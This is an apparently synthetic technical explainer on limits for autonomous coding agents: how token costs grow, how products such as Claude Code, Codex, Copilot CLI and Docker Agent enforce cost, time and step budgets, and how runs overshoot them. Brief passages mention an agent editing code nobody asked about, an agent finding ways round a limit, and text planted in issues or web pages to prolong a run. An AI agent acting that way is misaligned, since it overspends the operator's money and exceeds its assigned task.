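# Limits on cost, time and output for autonomous coding agents, and what happens when one is missing

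## How a coding agent can run out of control, and the limits set against it

An autonomous coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files in a loop, often for hours and often with nobody watching. People use well-known agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to fix bugs, add features and run tests. The operator usually pays by the amount of text the model processes, so a run that goes wrong costs money for as long as it lasts. It can also fill a repository with unwanted changes. Operators therefore limit how much a run may cost, how long it may last, how much output it may produce and how many steps it may take. They count on each limit to hold if another fails, but a program can accept a cost limit in its settings, check that it is a valid number, and then never compare it with what the run has spent.

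### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that the model writes a request, such as "read this file", and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. That software is the agent program, which engineers often call the harness, and the cycle of request, execution and result is the agent loop.

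Anthropic's documentation gives an example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. Each turn is one pass through the loop. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. In the second, it requests the source file and the test file. In the third, it requests an edit and another test run, and all the tests pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence and requests no tool, which ends the run.

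The run ended because the fourth response contained no tool request, which is the only test the basic loop applies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same rule at OpenAI and adds that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. The loop doesn't check whether the task is finished or whether recent turns achieved anything. Anthropic says that without limits the loop runs until the model finishes on its own, which is fine for a well-scoped task but can take a long time on a request like "improve this codebase". A single question to a chatbot is different because a cap on the length of the reply also caps its cost. *Agent Budget Policies and Session Limits*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives this difference as its main reason for setting budgets.

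### How the cost grows

Models read and write text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a 10-kilobyte web page is about 2,500 tokens. Providers charge per million tokens, and Anthropic's list price for output, the text a model writes, is five times its price for input, the text the model reads.

The input is where a long run gets expensive. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent program sends the whole conversation again at every turn: the instructions, every earlier request, every earlier result. Suppose the context (everything the model receives in one call) starts at c tokens and gains g tokens a turn. The first turn sends c tokens, the second c + g, the third c + 2g, and turn number k sends c + (k − 1)g. Adding up n turns gives

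n·c + g·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The second term contains n squared, and after a few dozen turns it swamps the first.

The table is based on a context that starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 each turn, at an illustrative price of $3 per million input tokens. The last column includes prompt caching, a discount on repeated text.

| Turns | Input tokens sent | Input cost without caching | Input cost if every repeat is a cache hit |
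| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 11.9 million | $36 | $4 |
| 200 | 43.8 million | $131 | $15 |
| 400 | 167.6 million | $503 | $53 |

Without caching, a 400-turn run costs about 3.8 times as much as a 200-turn run. The second 200 turns cost $371, nearly three times as much as the first 200, so an operator who notices a runaway late pays far more than one who notices it early. The cost also rises with the number of tokens each turn adds. At 4,000 tokens a turn instead of 2,000, a 200-turn run costs $251. These runs would fit in the million-token context window of most current Anthropic models; turn 400 sends 818,000 tokens.

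Prompt caching lowers the bill because the provider stores the work it did on the earlier part of the conversation and charges less to reuse it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and, on most models, a tenth of the input price each time a later call reads it back. On its newest models, a read costs a twentieth or a fortieth of the input price. In the 200-turn example, storing 418,000 tokens once costs $1.57, and reading back 43.4 million tokens at the discounted price costs $13.01.

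Bolin writes that cache hits make the computation for sampling the model linear rather than quadratic. The bill is lower but still grows quadratically, because the provider charges for every token read from the cache at every turn. Going from 200 turns to 400 multiplies the bill by about 3.6.

The discount also applies only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Bolin reports that an early version of Codex's support for external tools broke the match by listing the tools in an inconsistent order. If the cache missed at every turn and the program stored everything again, input for the 200-turn run would cost $164, more than it would without caching.

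Agent programs also compact the conversation when the context window (the most a model can take in one call) is nearly full, replacing the older part with a summary. Cost per turn then stops climbing, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. But compaction doesn't end the run, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. These could include an instruction about when to stop.

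Measurements of real runs broadly support this account. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software-repair tasks, four times each, and found that agents used on the order of a thousand times more tokens than chat or single-answer reasoning about code. They call the growth of input exponential, but the mechanism they describe, carrying the full history forward each round, produces the quadratic growth described above. In their close study of one model, re-read context was the largest part of the cost in every phase of the work.

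In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found a different split with another model, where output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Smékal attributes the split to prices and the cache hit rate. Run length probably matters too, since re-reading grows with the square of the number of turns while output grows only in proportion, and Smékal's runs were cheap, averaging about 12 to 56 cents depending on the reasoning setting. Input is therefore the main concern in runaway runs.

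### What sets off a runaway run

The simplest way for a coding agent to run out of control is a retry loop. A command fails, the error message is added to the context, and the model requests the same command or a near copy of it. Each retry is billed for the whole history again. Retry loops are the most common mechanism in the issue reports gathered for *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), which catalogues 63 confirmed overruns and 47 related entries.

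Milder versions occur in ordinary use. When Bai and colleagues ranked four runs of the same model on the same task by cost, the more expensive runs viewed and edited the same files repeatedly and were not reliably more accurate. The models generally used more tokens on 100 tasks that all eight failed than on tasks they all solved. GPT-5 used under half a million more, and Kimi-K2 about two million more. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because models cannot reliably recognise a task they cannot solve and give up. Setting a limit is difficult because the cost of healthy runs also varies a lot. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as much. A limit just above the average cost of a task would stop many good runs.

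Misread tasks are a second cause, and harder to spot because each step can look sensible. *The Agent That Wouldn't Stop*, a personal blog post on tianpan.co, gives an illustration, without data, of an agent that has a flaky test passing by the third minute, then goes on to "improve" code nobody mentioned and ends with four hundred changed lines in twelve files. Smékal's 2,700 runs give some idea of how much a task's wording matters on its own. Cutting a full specification down to a bare user story raised spending by 29.7% on average across five tasks, and by 115% on the worst of them. Those increases are far short of a runaway, and nearly all the runs succeeded. Each task was also a specific bug, with tests to settle whether the fix worked. The study didn't test open-ended tasks such as "Improve this codebase", which have no such stopping point.

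In fan-out, one agent starts several others that work at the same time. This can save tokens because each agent starts with a short context. On the figures above, five agents taking 40 turns each send a total of 11.8 million input tokens, compared with 43.8 million for one agent taking 200 turns. Fan-out is dangerous because ten agents that each run for 200 turns spend ten times as much money as one in roughly the same time, and a fault in the parent agent can make it keep starting more.

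Sometimes the fault is in the agent program itself. The inconsistent tool order in Codex looks harmless, since it would have changed only the bill and not the agent's work. A program can also resend a failed request endlessly or get stuck compacting a conversation. Better model behaviour does not help much with these faults, because the error is in the code around the model, where many of the limits are too.

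Finally, someone may make a run expensive on purpose. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes applications that let users trigger excessive and uncontrolled use of a model. In one form, called "denial of wallet", an attacker triggers so many operations that the owner's pay-per-use bill becomes ruinous. OWASP is describing language-model applications in general, but a coding agent is also exposed through the issue reports, web pages and other people's code it reads, any of which could contain text written to prolong its run. OWASP's remedies include timeouts, quotas for each user and caps on queued and total actions.

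### The limits, and how firmly they hold

A cost limit caps the money, or its equivalent in tokens, that a run may spend. A time limit caps how long a command, a model call or a whole run may last. An output limit caps how much a run produces, whether tokens in a response, text captured from a command or changes written to a repository. A step limit caps the number of turns or tool calls.

Any of these limits can be hard or soft. Program code enforces a hard limit by refusing or stopping work. In Anthropic's four-turn example, a step limit of two turns would end the run before the edit. A soft limit only warns, or lets work already under way finish before stopping the run. Anthropic's cost setting is soft because the program gets the cost of a response from the usage figures that come with it, and so compares spending with the limit after each response arrives. The operator therefore pays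 for the response that exceeds the limit.

An advisory budget is weaker than either. The operator writes "spend no more than five dollars" into the prompt, but no code tracks the spending. The limit depends on the model keeping track of its own consumption, and the evidence on how well models do this is discouraging. When Bai and colleagues asked models to estimate their token use before starting a task, the estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best, and every model underestimated. Models might keep a running total better than they forecast, but nothing stops the run if the model gets the total wrong or ignores it.

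It also matters how a cost limit handles missing usage figures, which Khan notes can occur when a client cancels a response partway through. A limit that fails open treats the missing figure as zero, or skips the comparison, and lets the run continue. One that fails closed stops the run. Failing open is convenient and usually harmless, and failing closed can stop a good job over one missing number. Even so, failing closed seems the better default for an unattended run with a real budget, because a stopped job can be restarted but the money can't be recovered. Operators can't always choose between the two, or tell which they have. Anthropic warns that after a session crash the cost fields in the final result may be zero, so an outside script that adds up costs across sessions can fail open without any sign of trouble.

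### Defence in depth

Engineers call layering safeguards "defence in depth", a term for an idea that began in the military. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, traces the idea to Hierakonpolis in Egypt around 2900 BC, where two parallel walls weakened attackers by making them get through one barrier after another. According to a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the phrase apparently entered nuclear safety in 1958 with the plutonium works at Hanford, and in 1965 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as a combination of consecutive and independent levels of protection that would all have to fail before anyone was harmed.

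The analogy with walls standing one behind another is loose in one respect, because the limits on a run usually all apply at the same time, and the run stops when it reaches any one of them. Some limits are still backstops, which the operator expects to take effect only when earlier controls have failed. For example, a monthly limit on the whole account can serve as a backstop to the limit on each run.

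People use the phrase for two different aims. One is to put several controls on the same quantity. For example, if a cost limit in the agent program fails, a second one at a gateway, a separate service that all model calls pass through, still caps the bill. The other aim is to put controls on different quantities, so that each catches a kind of misbehaviour the others miss. A step limit catches a fast retry loop, and a time limit catches a command that hangs without using tokens. The textbook chapter recommends layering for this second reason, while tianpan.co recommends it because an agent may find a way round any single limit.

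Problems start when an operator mistakes the second arrangement for the first. If a run has limits on cost, time, output and steps, only the cost limit is set in dollars. Without it, the other three restrict the bill only indirectly. In the example above, a limit of 200 steps allowed $15, $131 or $251 of input, depending on the cache and on how much text each turn added.

Every extra cap is another chance to stop a run that was doing fine, so redundant caps do have a downside, contrary to what the textbook chapter claims. The chapter is probably right, though, that most operators have too few caps rather than too many. The bigger worry is whether the caps are independent, as the IAEA's definition requires. Two cost limits that rely on the same out-of-date price list will both let the same run through, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure.

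## Cost limits: how spending is counted and stopped

To apply a cost limit, the agent program must keep a running total of what the run has spent. Each model response includes token counts but not a cost, so the program calculates the total from a price list. Designs differ mostly in when they compare that total with the limit. Most products check after each model call, which is simple but lets a run exceed the limit. The alternative is to reserve each call's maximum possible cost before making it.

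### Metering one model call

OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) gives complete code for setting money aside before spending it. (Programs call OpenAI's models through the Responses API.) The example is a support agent with $0.02 to spend on one customer's question about a delivery, but a coding agent would follow the same steps on every turn of its loop. The example uses invented prices per million tokens: $4 for ordinary input, $2 for input read from the cache, $8 for input written to the cache and $20 for output.

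1. The program asks the API to count the tokens in the prompt and gets 1,200. It can't know how long the reply will be, so it uses the maximum it will allow, 250 tokens.
2. It works out the highest price the call could have. Nobody knows yet how much of the input will come from the cache, so it charges all of it at the dearest input rate: (1,200 × $8 + 250 × $20) / 1,000,000 = $0.0146.
3. It adds that figure to the money already spent and the money set aside for other calls. If the sum is over the limit, it refuses the call. Otherwise it reserves the $0.0146.
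4. It sends the request, along with the 250-token cap on the reply.
5. When the response arrives, it reads the actual usage: 300 ordinary input tokens, 400 cached, 500 written to the cache and 200 of output. These come to exactly $0.01. The program records that as spent and puts the other $0.0046 back into the budget.
6. It returns to the first step for the next call.

In the example, the run ends there because a second reply could also cost up to $0.0146 and only $0.01 is left, so the program does not send the request. The second reply would actually have cost exactly $0.01, since the stand-in for the model in OpenAI's test code returns the same usage every time. But the program had to allow for the worst case, so half the budget stays unspent.

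In return, the limit holds exactly. Call the limit B, the money spent S, the money reserved for calls in progress R, and the highest possible cost of a new call h. The program sends the call only if

S + R + h ≤ B.

When the response arrives, the program subtracts h from R and adds the actual cost to S. If the actual cost never exceeds h, S + R can't exceed B, however many calls run at once. The check and the reservation must happen as one step, or two calls could reserve the same money. OpenAI's code uses a lock, which makes the second call wait until the first finishes reserving. The lock only works inside one Python process, so OpenAI tells anyone whose workers share a budget across several processes to keep that budget in a shared store that checks and reserves in one operation.

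The limit holds only if h is a true maximum, and much of the code protects that condition. The program won't call the real API until someone has marked the prices as checked. It also requires the operator to turn off automatic retries, presumably because a retry is a second billable request under a single reservation. The design fails closed, in the sense used in the previous section, so the program permanently blocks the run if the usage figures are missing or don't add up, if an unexpected model answered, or if the connection broke after the request was sent. An unconfirmed charge stays reserved even after a timeout, because the provider may still be processing the request.

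The controller covers only model tokens. It doesn't count fees for web searches and other hosted tools, storage costs, or the higher rates for long contexts on some models. Those higher rates matter for coding agents because their contexts get long.

### How far a run can overshoot

A program that checks spending after each call counts only the cost of finished calls and reserves no money for calls still running. Suppose it allows a new call whenever recorded spending is below the limit B, and the most expensive call costs m. An agent working alone makes one call at a time, so its last call starts when less than B has been spent and adds at most m. Total spending therefore stays below B + m.

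With fan-out, several calls can be in flight together. At the moment the last call starts, recorded spending is still below B, but up to k calls, including the new one, haven't reported their cost yet. Each of them can add up to m, which gives

total < B + k·m.

Suppose a run has a $10 limit and 20 agents, each with one call in flight, and the most expensive call costs $0.60, the price of 200,000 uncached input tokens at the $3 rate used earlier. If recorded spending is $9.99 when all 20 calls start, the program won't detect the overrun until they return, and the run can end at $21.99. The upper bound on spending is $22, more than double the limit.

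The overshoot, k·m, doesn't depend on B. The same 20 agents could take a $100 limit to $112, which many operators would accept, or a $1 limit to $13. Setting the limit lower to leave headroom works only if the overshoot is smaller than the amount the operator wants to stay under. A limit of $4 would guarantee that ten agents stay under $10, but 20 agents would need a limit of minus $2. With a $10 limit, a program that reserves money before each call would let 16 of the 20 calls start, holding $9.60, and make the other four wait or refuse them.

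The value of m grows with the context, so the overshoot is largest late in a run, when the run is also most likely to reach its limit. In the earlier example, the 400th turn sends 818,000 tokens and costs $2.45 if the cache misses. The bound holds only if the program checks spending after every call. If it checks less often, m has to cover everything the agent spends between two checks.

### Cost limits in current products

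Claude Code's non-interactive mode has a `--max-budget-usd` option, which is the soft limit described in the previous section. The program estimates the cost on the user's machine and ends the run with an error once the estimate exceeds the limit. It can't stop the first call, so if that call costs eight cents, a run with a one-cent limit will cost eight cents.

Anthropic's platform counts spending in Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service. According to Anthropic's *Session budgets*, the total includes tokens at each model's list price, web searches at a cent each and running time at $0.08 an hour. Customers with a negotiated discount will therefore reach the limit before their real bill does. The platform checks the total before each model request but lets requests already in flight finish, so a session with a 50-cent limit can stop at 53 cents. Anthropic puts the overshoot at no more than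 one request per thread, with one thread for each agent in the session. This is the k·m in the formula.

Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, ran a market-research agent with a limit of $0.10. The session stopped at $0.12 after about 14 seconds. Avilla then raised the limit to $5, and the agent finished its report at a total of $1.83. Avilla describes the limit as covering only token costs, which doesn't match the current documentation. At the listed price, the ten searches the agent made before it stopped would have used up the $0.10 on their own.

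Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, measures spending in credits worth one cent each. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* calls the session limit a soft cap, for the same reason as in Claude Code. The count includes sub-agents and background work such as compaction. GitHub says usage may "slightly exceed" the limit, but the excess can be a large share of a small limit. According to GitHub, most model calls cost more than 20 credits, and limits work best above 30. With a limit of 31 credits and calls that cost 21 each, the second call brings the total to 42, about a third over the limit.

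Docker Agent, which runs agents from a configuration file, has no budget by default. If an operator sets one, Docker Agent checks it between turns, according to Docker's *Budget*, so a model call or tool that has already started will finish. Docker therefore recommends leaving a little headroom. When the budget stops a run, the message shows which line of the configuration set the limit.

Codex also has a per-run limit, the "rollout budget", which OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration, lists as under development and off by default. It counts tokens, not dollars, and one total covers every agent thread in a run. By default, the program tells the model how much is left each time another tenth of the limit is used, so the model has an advisory budget as well as an enforced one. Once the total runs out, every thread aborts its turn the next time it records usage, as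 rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, describes. Calls already under way still finish, according to *Rollout Token Budgets*, a third-party guide, so the overshoot is again up to one call per thread.

A token limit needs no price list, but the operator has to decide how much each kind of token counts. By default, input and output tokens each count as one, although output usually costs several times as much. In the earlier example, the context starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a turn. If cached input counts in full, as the third-party guide describes, a limit of 100,000 tokens stops the run after its fifth call. The configuration example by rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] add rollout token budget configuration (1/N)* counts input at a tenth of its size. With that weight, the same limit lasts for 24 calls, leaving output aside.

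| Design | What it counts | When it checks | What happens at the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's example controller | Dollars, at the highest possible cost | Before each call | Refuses the call |
| Claude Code `--max-budget-usd` | Dollars, estimated on the user's machine | After each response | Ends the run with an error |
| Claude Managed Agents | Dollars, at list price | Between model requests | Pauses the session |
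| Copilot CLI | Credits worth $0.01 | After each response | Asks the user, or ends an unattended run |
| Docker Agent | Dollars or tokens | Between turns | Ends the run |
| Codex rollout budget | Weighted tokens | After each response | Aborts the turn on each thread |

The products also differ in how they handle a model without a known price. Docker shows a warning and counts the model's spending as zero, so the limit doesn't restrict that spending, though an operator who runs a private model can add its prices to the configuration. Anthropic refuses to start a budgeted session if any of its agents uses a model without a list price. Anthropic's choice is better for an unattended run, since nobody may be there to read a warning.

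### Pausing a run or ending it

All five products let a model call finish once it has started, but they differ in what happens to the run afterwards. Cutting a call off might save little, since the request can keep running at the provider after the client stops waiting.

A paused session in Claude Managed Agents keeps its conversation and files. It accepts the results of work already in progress but rejects new instructions. When the operator raises the limit above what the session has spent, work resumes automatically. The operator can also remove the limit but cannot restore it, because Anthropic lets operators add a budget only at the start of a session. Docker makes the stop final, reasoning that an operator who deliberately set a limit should have to edit the configuration to raise it. Copilot CLI either pauses or stops for good, depending on whether a user is there to respond.

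Pausing a run at its limit wastes less money than ending it, because an agent that starts again has to read the repository again, which adds to the cost. If the limit was simply too low, ending the run may also waste everything already spent. But after a pause, someone has to decide whether to raise the limit, and people can get used to saying yes. Avilla suggests that a supervisor program could receive a notice when a session pauses and make that decision, though a program that always raises the limit would leave the run without one.

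Neither method guarantees working code. An agent that reaches its limit after renaming a function in four of ten files leaves the repository broken either way. According to the third-party guide to Codex, letting the current response finish prevents half-applied patches. That may be true of a single edit, but not of a change that spans several files.

### One allowance or one for each sub-agent

If every sub-agent gets its own copy of the limit, the total the run can spend grows with the number of sub-agents. A parent and ten sub-agents with a $5 limit each can spend $55. Docker gives this as the reason that agents naming the same budget share it in its design. An operator can create separate budgets by giving them different names, and can also set a limit on the whole run. A misspelled budget name causes a configuration error rather than leaving an agent without a limit.

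One agent can use up a budget that several share. Khan ran four sub-agents at once on a shared $0.05, using Rig, an agent framework written in Rust. Total spending stayed within the limit, at $0.04, but the sub-agents got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, on a first-come, first-served basis. Fixed shares prevent this, but then money that one agent doesn't need can't go to another. A single budget for the run, with smaller limits on the agents most likely to overspend, seems a reasonable compromise. Docker's named budgets allow this, but Claude Managed Agents has no limits for individual threads.

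### Khan's experiments

Khan compared checking before the call with checking after it, using a retry loop that reproduces a reported failure in LangGraph, another agent framework. With Claude Sonnet 4 and a limit of $0.02, five existing mechanisms each went over the limit in all 30 runs. Khan's own library, which reserves money before each call, did not go over in any run.

The result is less one-sided than it looks, because three of the five mechanisms were step limits, which don't count money. Khan included these limits, from LangGraph and two similar frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, because operators use them to control costs. The two that do count money were a small piece of code that adds up spending inside the agent program and the budget feature of LiteLLM, a gateway. Both check spending after each call, and both let one call too many through.

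A second experiment measured the overspending. It used a limit of $0.0054 and three models, with ten runs for each combination. The two mechanisms that count money both let spending reach 168% of the limit on Claude Haiku 4.5, and between 105% and 116% on the other two models. The step limits did far worse on Haiku. With CrewAI's limit of five steps, spending reached 1,395% of the dollar limit, about 7.5 cents. On GPT-4o mini, the same five steps used 80% of the dollar limit. An operator who had tuned that step limit on GPT-4o mini and then switched to Haiku would have spent 17 times as much.

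Khan's library spent nothing on Haiku because it blocked the first call, whose highest possible cost was over the limit. That counts as a success for the limit, even though the agent did no work for the operator.

Khan notes that the 30 runs amount to little more than one run repeated, because the setting used removes almost all randomness from the model's choices. Better evidence comes from 160 runs on two models at four levels of randomness, in which the library never let spending exceed the limit. All of these runs tested retry loops with limits of a few cents at most, and the library's author ran the tests. Still, the outcome follows from the arithmetic, so a larger test would be unlikely to reverse it.

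In the delegation experiment, three sub-agents run concurrently and share a budget of $0.0006. Each checks that an estimated $0.00031 still fits in the budget, calls the model, and records the cost when the answer arrives. While the first sub-agent waits for its answer, the other two make the same check. No cost has been recorded yet, so all three see the full budget as available. Programmers call this a race. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5.

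| How the program handles the budget | Limit | Runs over the limit | Sub-agents that ran | Average spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared, no lock (Python) | $0.0006 | 30 of 30 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 |
| Shared, with a lock and reservations (Python) | $0.0006 | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 | $0.00023 |
| Split in three, ownership types (Rust) | $0.0006 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 3 | $0 |
| Split in three, ownership types (Rust) | $0.0010 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 |

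The lock prevents the overshoot, but it can also block sub-agents that the budget could cover. Two reservations of $0.00031 come to $0.00062, over the limit, so only one sub-agent ran, although two would have cost $0.00046. If the second had waited for the first to finish instead of giving up, its reservation would have fitted. Splitting the budget was worse at the lower limit, because each share came to $0.0002, too little for any sub-agent to start.

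The ownership types in the table are a feature of the Rust programming language, where each value has one owner. When one part of a program hands a value to another, the first part can't use it again, and the compiler rejects a program that tries. Khan made the budget a value of this kind that code can't copy. Such a value is called "affine", which means the program may use it at most once. Spending uses up the budget and returns a smaller one, while splitting uses it up and returns two that add up to the original. Khan then wrote the faulty program in Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three.

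The type system protects the programmer against forgetting the lock, but it doesn't limit spending any better. Khan found that a Rust program with an ordinary lock also stayed within the limit, though with a much shorter prompt. For an agent working alone, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did as well as the library, with no overshoots in 30 runs. Most operators can therefore ignore the type system, especially as none of the 21 agent projects in Khan's survey is written in Rust, but they do need good estimates. A Python imitation of the library with cruder estimates reserved too little and spent 168% of the limit on one model and 153% on another.

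### What reservation costs

By default, Khan's library reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. It estimates the number of tokens as the text's length in bytes, doubles that for Anthropic's models, and assumes the longest permitted reply. Over 5,190 calls, the average reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost and the median was 2.5 times. An adaptive estimate lowered the median to 2.1. Counting the tokens exactly lowered it to about 1.0 to 1.1, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

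The program returns whatever a call doesn't use, so the extra isn't charged. But that money is unavailable while calls are running, and setting it aside ends runs early. In a test with a single agent on Rig, 40 small tasks had a $0.05 limit. The library allowed 22, refused 18 and left about a fifth of the money unspent.

For a coding agent, the cache makes this worse even when the token count is exact. The 200th turn of the earlier example sends 418,000 tokens. OpenAI's method would price them all as cache writes, at $3.75 per million, and reserve $1.57 for the input. If the cache works, the input costs 13 cents, so the reservation is nearly twelve times too large. An agent working alone could stop with up to $1.57 of its limit unspent. With a check after each call, it would normally go over by about 13 cents, which seems better unless the limit has to be exact. With the same check, 20 such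 agents whose cache has stopped working could go over by $31, and reservation is then worthwhile.

Reasoning models are harder to meter because they write out a chain of thought before they answer, and providers bill for it even when they don't show it. Khan puts these hidden tokens at 5 to 50 times the visible reply and argues that the usual cap on output doesn't cover them, so the reservation has no true maximum. OpenAI, however, says the output total in its own interface already includes reasoning tokens. OpenAI's controller also blocks the run if that total exceeds the cap. Where a provider doesn't cap reasoning along with the reply, Khan recommends using the provider's own setting for reasoning as the main control and the reservation as a second layer.

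Every method of counting spending fails if the usage figures are wrong. Khan cites four reports of Pydantic AI, another framework, receiving or passing on missing or wrong usage data, and then simulated a provider that underreports cost. When the provider reported half of the true cost, 666 of 1,000 runs went over a two-cent limit, and the average overshoot across all 1,000 runs was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every run went over, by an average of 138%. Correcting the total against the real bill after every three calls cut that average to 23%. This correction needs billing data that is only minutes old, but OpenAI's cost reports show daily totals.

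## Time limits: what the clock measures and what it stops

When a command hangs, the agent program waits for the result and makes no model calls. The run spends nothing on tokens and takes no steps, so it can hang for days without reaching a cost or step limit. If the command also prints nothing, the run won't reach an output limit either, and only a time limit will end it.

Ordinary mistakes cause hangs. A test can wait for a keypress, or the model can start a web server, which runs until someone stops it. In 2024, a user of OpenDevin, an early open-source coding agent, reported this kind of hang in *If running a command that never returns, it gets stuck*. It happened with Storybook, a tool that serves previews of interface components. The fix included a hint about timeouts in the model's prompt, but the hint helps only if the model acts on it.

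Remote tools can hang a run too. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents on tools that sometimes didn't respond at all, with a limit of 3,000 seconds per task and a step limit of 25 or 40, depending on the framework. The step limit couldn't have ended a task that was waiting for a tool to respond, because no new step would begin.

### Four clocks

A time limit on a single command is the most common kind. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code allows two minutes by default, and the model can request up to ten. A limit on a single model call protects against a provider that stops responding. Claude Code has a separate setting for this, and an example in Anthropic's *Environment variables* allows 20 minutes for a model call and five for a command. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) includes a deadline for unresponsive providers among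 30 design decisions for agent programs. Joshi's own program failed at least part of the check on that decision.

The other two clocks cover the whole run. Elapsed time starts when the run starts and never pauses. Working time excludes waiting, though programs define waiting differently.

The choice of clock matters even for a single command. Codex used to count the time a user took to approve a command as part of the command's timeout. Bolin explains in *waiting for an elicitation should not count against a shell tool timeout* that a command with a ten-second timeout failed unless the user approved it very quickly. Bolin added a stopwatch that excludes the wait for approval.

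In SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent traces, about 338,000 Codex tool calls took 598.6 hours from request to recorded result. The tools were not running for about 22% of that time. For the tool that launches commands, the share was two thirds. The median gap was 0.16 seconds, but one in a hundred lasted more than ten seconds. The data can't separate time spent on approvals from time spent on shell startup and scheduling.

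### What counts as working time

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) software for testing models, can limit a run's elapsed time and its working time. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* defines working time as elapsed time minus waiting, which includes queueing for a model connection, retrying a request after a rate limit, and asking a person to approve an action. A limit on working time is fairer because the time a run spends waiting for a busy provider doesn't count against it.

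Docker Agent's `max_time` also measures working time, but Docker defines it as the total length of the agents' turns. Time between turns, when the user is reading or typing, doesn't count. If it did, a ten-minute break would use up a two-minute limit. Docker makes no exception for rate limits, so retries within a turn presumably count.

Suppose an agent works for 8 minutes, spends another 12 minutes of the same turn on retries, and then waits 30 minutes for the user's next message. Of the 50 minutes elapsed, Docker Agent's clock would count 20 and Inspect's would count 8, so a 10-minute working limit would stop the run in Docker Agent but not in Inspect.

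When agents run in parallel, the time Docker counts can exceed elapsed time. Five agents that work simultaneously for four minutes use 20 minutes of `max_time` if Docker adds up their turns as described. In Inspect, working time can't exceed elapsed time.

Neither working-time limit reliably catches a hung command. Inspect checks its working limit only at intervals, such as when the agent calls the model, and a hung command can prevent the next check. The clock also stops while a run waits for approval, so an unattended run could wait forever. Background processes can keep running during that wait without adding to working time. UK AISI therefore tells users to always set an elapsed-time limit as well, and gives an example with limits of 10 minutes of working time and 30 minutes of elapsed time.

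Docker Agent checks `max_time` and its cost limit only between turns. If a command hangs, the turn may never end, so neither limit would be checked. An operator therefore needs a timeout on the command itself, or another program that can kill the whole run. A limit on elapsed time can also stop a healthy run that is only waiting for a slow provider.

### Stopping a command

To stop a command, a program usually sends it a signal, a short message that the operating system delivers. Ctrl-C sends the INT signal, and TERM is the standard request to exit. A command can catch or ignore either of these, but not KILL, which ends it immediately.

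GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs, uses all three when someone cancels a run. According to GitHub's *Workflow cancellation reference*, the machine running the job sends INT, waits 7.5 seconds, then sends TERM and waits another 2.5 seconds. If the command is still running, the machine kills it along with the processes it started. After five minutes, the server forcibly ends anything marked for cancellation that is still running.

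The ten seconds before the kill give the command time to finish writing a file or delete a lock. GNU's `timeout`, the standard command-line tool for time limits, sends TERM once and follows it with KILL only if the operator adds an option. In one of GNU's examples, a 20-second command with a five-second limit ignores TERM and runs for the full 20 seconds. `timeout` still returns 124, the exit code for a command that timed out, so that code doesn't prove that the command stopped on time. If the operator adds a KILL three seconds after the first signal, the command stops after about eight seconds.

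Ten seconds is seldom long enough to finish a change across several files, so saving work throughout the run is safer. Joshi describes programs that store each tool result as soon as the tool finishes, so a crash doesn't lose completed results. The agent program described in *Agentao* (2026) also keeps the conversation usable by writing a result even for a tool call it cancelled, because some model interfaces require a result for every call.

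On GitHub Actions, an operator can mark a cleanup step to run after cancellation, for example to upload unfinished changes. The *github actions signal handling demo* found that such a step got about four minutes before GitHub killed it. If cleanup ran past the job's overall timeout, GitHub kept no logs, so the agent should stop well before that timeout.

### Work that continues after the limit

A program can stop waiting for a piece of work without stopping the work. Sometimes this is deliberate. In OpenClaw, an agent program that can run Codex, several callers can share one startup, so a caller whose time runs out stops waiting and leaves the startup running for the others. But an operator who sets a time limit to contain a run usually expects the work to stop.

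A blocking tool can prevent a time limit from stopping an agent on time. Many agent programs written in Python switch between tasks only when the current task pauses, and a time limit can cancel a task only at one of those pauses. Inspect's elapsed-time limit on a block of code works this way. *Execution Limits*, from the documentation of the small agent framework AgentMD, warns that a tool that never pauses may delay cancellation. If such a tool blocks for 40 minutes, AgentMD's default limit of 300 seconds might take effect 35 minutes late.

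A program can also report a timeout while the tool is still running. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks with small scripted programs and found that in several of them a tool's action could still take effect after the framework had reported a timeout. One framework avoided the problem by not allowing a timeout on a tool it couldn't cancel. The tests don't measure how often these late actions occur in practice.

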